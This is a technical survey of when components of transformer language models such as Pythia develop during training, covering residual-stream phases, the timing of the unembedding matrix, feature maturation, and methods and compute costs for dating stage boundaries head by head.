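The researchers gave the model 96 long documents and described the vectors in each layer with two numbers. The first, u, compares how far a document's average vector lies from the other documents with how much the vectors vary inside the document:

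u = |δ|² / √(tr C²)

Here δ is the distance vector between the averages, and C is the covariance matrix of the tokens within the document. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The second number, (tr C)² / tr C², is the effective number of directions in which the tokens vary. The two numbers give each layer a point on a plane, and a document traces a path across the plane as it passes through the network.

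In eight fully trained models from other families, the paths entered one small central region and stayed there. In most of 156 networks with random weights in their layers, the paths drifted away from that region. The researchers call these outcomes the working and drifting phases, and they used the two groups of networks to draw the boundary between the phases.

In Pythia-1.4B, almost none of the points from the deeper half of the layers were in the working region at step 256, but the vast majority were at step 512. Between the same two checkpoints, a measure of how much a path's movement in one layer carries on into the next fell from a level typical of the random networks to about zero, the value for finished models. This measure matters because the untrained Pythia-1.4B also had its points in the central region, but its paths were only passing through.

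The jump falls between steps 256 and 512, or 0.2 to 0.4 per cent of the way through training. There is no public checkpoint between those steps, so the change could have taken 10 steps or all 256. The evidence for it also comes from one training run. A third measure, which shows whether nearby paths move closer together, turned positive without a jump.

The researchers counted how many points had crossed the boundary, which is more informative than a shift in an average. With 96 documents and 12 deeper layers there are 1,152 points, so if nearly all of them crossed, most of the layers must have been affected. But one component could have caused this. Suppose the tokens within a document vary equally, with variance 1, in 100 directions, and |δ|² is 1. Then u is 0.1. If one early layer adds a vector that all the document's tokens share, and this raises |δ|² to 10, u becomes 1 in that layer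 and in every layer above it, even if the other layers' weights haven't changed.

Song and colleagues compare the jump in the residual stream with the formation of induction heads. But in the slightly smaller Pythia-1B, Xu found fewer than three induction heads at about 1.1 billion tokens (roughly step 512), so the jump probably reflects something that happened before most induction heads formed.

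### A matrix with its own schedule

All of a transformer's predictions pass through the unembedding, the matrix that turns the last layer's vector into a score for each token. It has one row per token, and a token's score is the product of its row with the vector. Training changes both, so the change in a score has three parts:

Δ(h · w) = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

where h is the vector and w is the row. For example, let h be a single number that stays at 2. If the row for "are" minus the row for "is" goes from −0.1 to 0.3, the difference between the two scores goes from −0.2 to 0.6. Choosing between these two words only, the model's probability for "are" rises from 45 to 65 per cent, although nothing has changed in any layer below.

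He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, asked when this matrix develops. They fitted one dictionary of directions, called features, to every token's row at 32 checkpoints. The method rebuilds each row from a small number of features, which can grow, shrink or rotate between checkpoints. The researchers combined six measures of how much the features change from one checkpoint to the next into a score that is high only when several kinds of change coincide. To test the highest-scoring window, they shifted the six curves in time independently, which keeps each curve's shape but breaks any alignment between them.

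| Model | Window with the highest score | p-value against shifted curves |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Steps 512–1,600 | 0.005 |
| Pythia-1B | Steps 512–1,600 | 0.005 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Steps 512–1,600 | 0.04 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Steps 9,000–28,000 | 0.12 |

The Pythia window covers 0.4 to 1.1 per cent of training. The OLMo-2 window comes at 1 to 3 per cent of that model's main training stage, but the test doesn't distinguish it from chance. Of 21 dictionaries fitted to Pythia models, 20 gave the same window and one gave the adjacent window. Measures that don't use a dictionary show the largest movement slightly earlier, in the intervals ending at step 256 or 512, about when the residual stream of Pythia-1.4B changed.

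This is the most careful test of a shared boundary in these studies, but all six curves describe one matrix. It shows that several kinds of change coincided within the unembedding, but it didn't test whether the heads changed at the same time. The features in the matrix didn't all follow the same curve. In Pythia-160M and 1B, some peaked early and decayed, others persisted, and others emerged late. In OLMo-2-7B, most emerged late. The share of each type depends on the checkpoints used. Early-decaying features made up 24 per cent of the main Pythia-1B dictionary but only 0.02 per cent of one that started at step 256.

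As the unembedding develops, it can make a change in behaviour look like a change in the whole network. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal vectors, to tell whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. In Pythia-6.9B, the probe was almost perfect by step 512, while the model's own choice of verb form was still at chance. In Pythia-1B, decoding the vectors from step 256 with the unembedding from step 1,000 lowered the loss on Wikipedia text by 1.50 nats, averaged over nine languages. For vectors from step 512, the reduction was only 0.15 nats.

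When one matrix catches up, the model can improve on many kinds of text at once. Similarly, if a researcher dates a head's development by its effect on token scores, a change in the unembedding can make several heads seem to develop together. Dates based on where a head attends don't have this problem.

### Features that mature at different rates

Another way to look for shared phases is to track the features a network represents internally. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's internal vectors into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A crosscoder does this for several checkpoints at once, so the same feature can be tracked from one to the next.

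*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) used a series of sparse autoencoders on checkpoints of Pythia-410M and concluded that features develop in three phases. Features for particular tokens were usually present from the first checkpoints, and features for broader concepts formed more gradually. Some features kept their meaning throughout, while others changed meaning. The phases therefore overlap, since some features have already settled while others are still forming.

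*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found a similar order in Pythia-1B, from features for single tokens to features for grammatical groups such as nouns derived from verbs. This shift continued after accuracy had levelled off. One comparison used checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, with more than 98 per cent of training between the second and the third, so it could show the direction of change but not when a phase occurred. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) could place a boundary between phases only to within a factor of ten, because it used six checkpoints of a model with 1.8 billion weights, the first five at steps 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000.

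Probes also show different rates of development within a single run. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), probes for sentiment and for simple moral contrasts rose from chance to their plateau within a single 1,000-step interval, while probes for syntax and for meanings that depend on several words improved gradually. The study suggests that a network can quickly learn a distinction carried by a single word from local word statistics, but takes longer to learn one that combines several words. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that language models' representations of numbers developed smoothly from the start of training.

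A measure of the whole network's gradients also shows no sharp transition. In *Finite-Size Gradient Transport in Large Language Model Pretraining*, Wang and Du (2026) mark the largest 10 per cent of the weights' gradients as active. They then spread part of each active value to neighbours on an artificial random graph, and repeat this until no value exceeds the threshold. They measure how the total number of active events grows with model size. In earlier experiments on small algorithmic tasks, the exponent of this growth crossed 1 near the point where the network began to generalise. In two families of language models, including Pythia models with 14 to 410 million weights, it stayed close to 1 after the start of training.

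That is mild evidence against a sharp network-wide transition later in training. The exponent comes from comparing models of different sizes at the same step, so a transition that happened at a different step for each size could look gradual. Wang and Du also leave the start of training out of their summaries, which is when the changes in the residual stream and the unembedding happened.

### What could make components change together

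The residual stream is the most direct link between components, because a useful change in an early layer can lead to changes in the later layers that use its output. If checkpoints are far apart, these changes could look simultaneous.

Influence also runs the other way, through the gradients. If αⱼ is the probability the model gives to token j, and token c is the correct one, the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's vector is

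Σ αⱼwⱼ − w_c

where wⱼ is token j's row in the unembedding. In other words, it is the average row, weighted by probability, minus the correct token's row. If all the rows are the same, the gradient is zero, and no layer below the unembedding has a reason to change. Li and colleagues use this expression in their theory, but it also shows how one matrix could hold back every component at once.

Suppose two tokens each have probability ½, and their rows are the single numbers 0.1 and −0.1. When the first token is correct, the gradient is −0.1. If the rows grow to 1 and −1 while the probabilities stay the same, the gradient becomes −1, so the training signal to all the heads and layers below is ten times as strong. This example overstates the effect on a real model. Pythia and OLMo-2 were trained with AdamW, which adjusts each weight's step to the usual size of its gradients, so a signal ten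 times as strong does not produce steps ten times as large.

He and colleagues tested the influence of the unembedding by training small models with 31 million weights and changing only that matrix's learning rate. The typical feature in the unembedding peaked at step 128 with a quarter of the normal rate, step 64 with the normal rate, and step 32 with four times the normal rate. With the faster unembedding, the models' outputs also caught up sooner with what a probe could read from their internal vectors. The final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats. The experiment shows that one part of the network can shift when behaviour changes, but the researchers didn't measure whether the heads also developed earlier. They ran each setting once, and the unembedding holds about 42 per cent of the weights in these models, compared with about 10 per cent in Pythia-1B.

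The embedding turns each token into the vector that the first layer receives. When the vectors for two similar words move closer together, every head that reads them receives more similar inputs. He et al. cite 2026 work by Papadimitriou and Prince in which the vocabulary embeddings also became organised early in training.

Components could develop in sync even without such connections, because they all learn from the same text, which pushes them to learn its most frequent patterns first. This would explain why Im and colleagues found that almost every layer of Pythia-1.4B matched the same simple formulas early in training.

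Li and colleagues reproduced their three phases in a model with no heads, only a linear map followed by an unembedding. This required some tokens to be much more common than others and the vectors to have fewer entries than there were tokens. The model first separated the common tokens, then its vectors spread out as it became more confident about them. The rare tokens separated last and had to reuse existing directions. The strongest of these directions grew fastest, which caused the contraction. The contraction disappeared when the researchers made all tokens equally common or gave the vectors enough entries. The geometric phases of a large model could therefore come from the statistics of the text and the size of its vectors, regardless of what the heads do.

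The learning-rate schedule could also cause phases shared by the whole network, because it changes the step size of every weight at once. Its initial ramp-up coincides with the early collapse that Li and colleagues found. However, halving the ramp-up in one of He and colleagues' small models did not move the typical peak of the unembedding's features.

The evidence for a shared influence is strongest in the first 1 or 2 per cent of training. He and colleagues found that once the unembedding had reorganised, each checkpoint's vectors were decoded best by its own unembedding or that of a neighbouring checkpoint, so the matrix no longer lagged behind the layers. Many of the changes in separate heads came well after this reorganisation. For example, a name-mover head in Pythia-160M stopped moving names at about 30 billion tokens.

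## How to look for stages component by component

Nobody appears to have published a complete search for component-local stages in a large model, with a curve for every head, dated boundaries in each curve and a test of whether the boundaries coincide. The steps have been published separately, however. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024), another version of the study of stages LM1 to LM5, gives enough detail about settings and computing time to plan the remaining work.

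| Step | Who has done it | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate an LLC curve for every head | Wang and colleagues | 3 million weights, 16 heads |
| Follow every head by its contribution to predictions | Hakimi and colleagues | 7 billion weights, 1,024 heads |
| Find boundaries with a program | Hoogland and colleagues, on whole-network LLC curves | 3 million weights |
| Match heads between runs by curve shape | Wang and colleagues | 3 million weights, four runs |
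| Test whether several curves change together | He and colleagues, on six curves for one matrix | 7 billion weights |

### Choosing the unit

A head is a natural unit because researchers know how to label heads. A layer gives fewer curves and is easier to compare between runs, since layer 3 is the same part of the architecture in every run. A circuit can also be a unit if its heads vary together, but researchers must know the circuit in advance.

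Measuring whole heads can hide changes that show up in smaller groups of weights. In *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, Wang, Tang and Qi (2026) tested whether groups of weights in the Pythia models keep moving in their recent directions. In Pythia-70M, almost no group the size of a whole head met their fixed threshold. But when they tested single rows (the weights that produce one entry of a head's query, key or value vector), 42.1 per cent of the rows in layer 4 met it at step 84,000.

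The best unit may be a direction spread over many neurons rather than a named part of the network. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and looked for parts whose removal harmed one task but spared another. In one type of network, no set of neurons had this effect, and the separation score was 0.00. The score rose to 0.37 after a learned rotation of the network's internal vectors, and to 0.47 with a more flexible linear map. The two tasks used separate directions spread over the same neurons.

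They studied finished networks. To follow a learned grouping through training, researchers would have to either fit it once or refit it at every checkpoint. A grouping fitted at the end may not suit the early network, while refitting changes the unit being tracked, and that change could be mistaken for a boundary between stages.

### Drawing the curves and dating the boundaries

Hoogland and colleagues warn that sampler settings that work at the final checkpoint can give diverging estimates earlier in training, so the settings need checking at several points. They recommend plotting the running estimate against the number of sampling steps to see whether a chain has diverged, has not yet settled or has moved to a region with lower loss.

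Their program for finding plateaus would work unchanged on a head's curve. Researchers should fix the smoothing, tolerance and time axis before looking at the results, and use the same choices for every head. They also need to know how much the estimates vary. For the regression model, the standard deviation between LLC estimates with different random numbers was 4.2, averaged over training, which is more than the LLC's rise of 3.56 during all of stage LR5.

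With hundreds of curves, false boundaries become common. If noise produced one false boundary in each of 384 curves, at a random one of 154 checkpoints, about 92 per cent of the checkpoints would have a boundary in at least one head. Anyone who already suspected that something happened at a particular step would almost certainly find a head that seemed to support it.

Some errors also affect many curves at once, which is worse because they imitate a network-wide boundary:

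- Every head's estimate subtracts the checkpoint's own loss. If researchers measure that loss once and reuse it, an error of 0.01 nats shifts every head's estimate by 0.3 in the same direction, because nβ is 30.
- If researchers reuse the same noise and text batches for every head, an unusual batch can bend all the curves together. Each head should therefore have its own random numbers, kept the same from one checkpoint to the next.
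- A faulty checkpoint changes every component. Wang, Tang and Qi found that the public Pythia-1B checkpoint for step 116,000 contains weights that seem to come from a different run, while those for steps 115,000 and 117,000 are nearly identical to each other. A search that included it would find a sharp change in every head.

Widely spaced checkpoints can also make separate changes look simultaneous, and heavy smoothing blurs the order of nearby changes. Dates should therefore be intervals, such as "between steps 3,000 and 4,000", and if the intervals for two heads overlap, their order is unknown.

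### Matching heads between runs

A stage boundary that appears in one training run may be an accident, so the search needs several runs and a way to match heads across them, since corresponding heads can be in different positions in each run.

Wang and colleagues matched heads by the shape of their curves, and the matching had errors in layer 0 in two of the three repeat runs. Curve shape is a good way to guess a head's function but a poor basis for comparing when heads' curves turn, because heads matched for having similar curves would be expected to turn at similar times anyway.

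To compare timing across runs, it is better to match heads by function. Researchers can use attention patterns on random tokens, the tokens whose predictions suffer most when a head is ablated, or susceptibilities, which separated the heads of the induction circuit in all four runs of the two-layer model. They should check function at several checkpoints, because labels from the final one miss heads that changed roles. Heads may also not match one to one. The original run has two induction heads and the first repeat has one, so researchers should compare when the first induction head formed in each run and report separately when the last one formed.

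Larger units are easier to match between training runs. Wang, Tang and Qi compared which parts of image classifiers moved most predictably in different runs. For small groups of weights, the overlap between runs was 0.115 to 0.135, compared with 0.111 by chance. For whole tensors, such as one layer's weight matrix, the overlap between runs with different random seeds was 0.58 to 0.80 at the same point late in training.

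### Testing whether boundaries coincide

After finding each head's boundaries, researchers can count how many heads have a boundary in the same stretch of training and compare that count with chance. Suppose training is divided into 50 windows of equal length on a logarithmic axis, and each head has boundaries in five of them, chosen at random. In a model with 384 heads, about 38 heads would have a boundary in any given window, and a window with 60 or more would occur in fewer than one in twenty training runs. In a model with 16 heads, the average is 1.6 and the corresponding threshold is seven heads, almost half the model.

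Large models therefore make this test more sensitive, even though their whole-network curves should plateau less often. But a more sensitive test can also detect a change confined to a small part of the network. Sixty heads are only 16 per cent of the model's heads, and with 16 heads per layer they might all be in four layers. A boundary counts as network-wide only if the excess over chance is large as well as statistically clear, extends across most layers and types of head, and recurs in other runs.

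The assumption of random windows is also too simple. All heads start from random weights and change a lot early in training, so their boundaries would cluster there even if the heads didn't influence one another. He and colleagues shift each curve in time, which is better because it preserves the curve's shape. The shifts should be small, perhaps up to a factor of two in training steps, because larger ones would move early changes into late training, where such changes are rare.

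Heads can also be compared across repeat training runs. Heads in separate runs can't influence each other, but they share the architecture, the learning-rate schedule and the kind of text. If the stage boundaries of heads in the same run match no more closely than those of heads from different runs, these shared conditions are enough to explain the match. If they match more closely, something inside the network is probably coordinating them.

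### A null test on groups of weights

Wang, Tang and Qi give an example of testing a group against chance, although they test how weights move, not when stages begin. For each group, they take the five most recent changes between checkpoints and the total movement over the next five. The *future residual ratio* is the length of the part of that movement outside the recent directions, divided by the length of the whole movement. If all the recent changes lie along one axis, and the group then moves 3 units along it and 4 at right angles to it, the ratio is 4/5. A low ratio means that recent changes help to predict where the weights go next.

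The size of the group also affects the ratio. With five recent directions, a group of 16 weights that moves at random has a ratio of about 0.83, while a group of 32,768 has a ratio of almost exactly 1. In the image classifiers, 31.2 per cent of the groups of 16 fell below a threshold of 0.7, but chance accounted for about 25 of those percentage points.

The researchers therefore built their null by redrawing the groups:

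1. They pooled all the weights of the same type in one layer, such as all the query, key and value weights.
2. They shuffled the weights into new groups of the same sizes. Each weight kept its own path through training, and only its companions changed.
3. They recomputed the ratio for the new groups, with enough shuffles to give about 200 values or more.
4. They counted a real group only if its ratio was lower than 95 per cent of these values.

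In Pythia-70M, 51 of the 144 head-sized groups of query, key and value weights passed the test at step 19,000, and only 3 passed at step 20,000. This looks like a sharp boundary on a plot, but the drop came from the null. The threshold from the shuffled groups fell from 0.9937 to 0.7201, while the median ratio of the real groups barely moved, from 0.9959 to 0.9952.

A check at step 25,000 suggests why. About 1 per cent of the weights had moved a long way, and they moved together across heads, so a random group that included some of them looked predictable too. The test measures whether a head's weights belong together more than a random mixture of weights from the same layer. When weights in all the heads start to move together, the mixture becomes coherent and the heads stop standing out. Used alone, this null would hide the shared changes that a search for network-wide stages is meant to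 find. Researchers should always plot the measurement and its null as separate curves.

The same idea works for circuits. In the two-layer model, one can measure how far apart the boundaries of the two previous-token heads and two induction heads are, and compare this with random sets of two heads from each layer. There are 784 such sets, enough for a meaningful test. Testing the two induction heads alone would allow only 28 pairs, too few for a strong result.

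The study also gives a small example of component timing in a larger model. In the shallow and middle layers of Pythia-70M, the heads changed at the same times but in unrelated directions. The share of predictable rows peaked at different times in different layers, at step 28,000 in layer 5 and step 84,000 in layer 4. In Pythia-410M, by contrast, the share rose at the same time in layers 18 to 21. These are single runs, and the researchers draw no conclusion about what the weights were learning.

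### What a full search would cost

Computing the whole-network curve for the 3-million-weight model took about 200 hours on an A100. Later runs with fewer chains took about 2 TPU-hours. Going from 20 chains to one can cut the time by at most a factor of 20, so part of the hundredfold difference must have another cause, such as the hardware.

Computing a curve for every head multiplies the compute time by the number of heads. Freezing the other weights saves little time, because each sampling step still needs a forward pass through the whole network and a backward pass at least as far as the head's layer. For 16 heads, the A100 figure rises to 3,200 hours, or about 640 hours with the four chains per estimate that Wang and colleagues used, assuming the same number of checkpoints.

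Hoogland and colleagues found that the compute needed for an estimate grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. Pythia-1.4B has about 470 times as many weights as their model, and it has 384 heads (24 layers of 16). The table starts from the 2 TPU-hours and assumes about 500 checkpoints for the small model and the 154 public ones for Pythia.

| Curves | Small model, TPU-hours | Pythia-1.4B, TPU-hours |
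|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 2 | 290 |
| Every layer | 4 | 7,000 |
| Every head | 32 | 110,000 |

A full set of head curves for Pythia-1.4B would take one TPU about 13 years, so researchers will need to be selective. At the same rate, estimates for 20 heads at 40 checkpoints would take about 1,500 TPU-hours. These figures are extrapolated over a factor of several hundred and could easily be wrong by a factor of five. They also leave out the time needed to tune the sampler, which Ji and colleagues found difficult in Pythia-1B, and to repeat runs.

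### Cheaper measures

Cheaper measures can narrow the search to those 20 heads, but each has blind spots.

| Measure | Why it is cheaper | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Needs only forward passes | Roles that several heads share; results can depend on what replaces the output |
| Attention-pattern scores | One forward pass covers every head | Any behaviour that nobody has thought to test for |
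| Total curvature | Easier to tune than the LLC | Clear turning points, and all effects beyond the second derivative |
| Predictability of weight movement | Needs no GPU and no text | Any direct link to the loss, and the first 7,000 steps |
| One LLC curve per layer | 24 curves in place of 384 | Heads in a layer that change in opposite directions |

The weight-movement measure takes little compute. With 16 processor cores, Wang, Tang and Qi needed about 25 minutes per checkpoint for Pythia-410M, including the null, or about 51 hours for all 123 checkpoints. But each value depends on weights from 5,000 steps before the checkpoint to 5,000 steps after it, so the measure can date changes only roughly. They also started at step 7,000 to avoid the learning-rate warm-up, which left out the period when the evidence for network-wide change is strongest.

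These measures are better for choosing which heads to study than for finding when those heads develop. In the two-layer model, ablation and the wrLLC largely agreed about the heads at the end of training, but not about head 0:0 earlier in training. A sensible check is to first run both the wrLLC and a measure that needs less compute on a small model, and see which stage boundaries the second one misses.

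### Starting with the whole network

A whole-network curve is still the best first pass. In Pythia-1.4B, it takes less than 1 per cent of the compute needed for a full set of head curves, and it needs no matching between runs. It also requires no theory of what the model is learning, whereas attention scores and circuit tests detect only what researchers already know how to describe. In the two-layer model, for example, the LM4 boundaries indicated when the induction heads formed.

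With a few times the compute, researchers can add whole-network curves on code, mathematics or another language, which may reveal changes that are hidden by averaging over the training mix. They can then make most of their head-by-head estimates around the boundaries that appear. They should also make some in the flat and smooth parts of the curve, because opposite changes can cancel and many small ones can blend together. If those parts have as many local boundaries as the plateaus do, the whole-network curve is a poor guide for that model.

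Saving more checkpoints when training a new model makes all of this easier. Pythia-1.4B's 154 checkpoints take up 436 gigabytes. Saving one every 100 steps would take about 4 terabytes of storage, which costs little compared with the computing time, and would narrow most dates from a 1,000-step window to a 100-step window.
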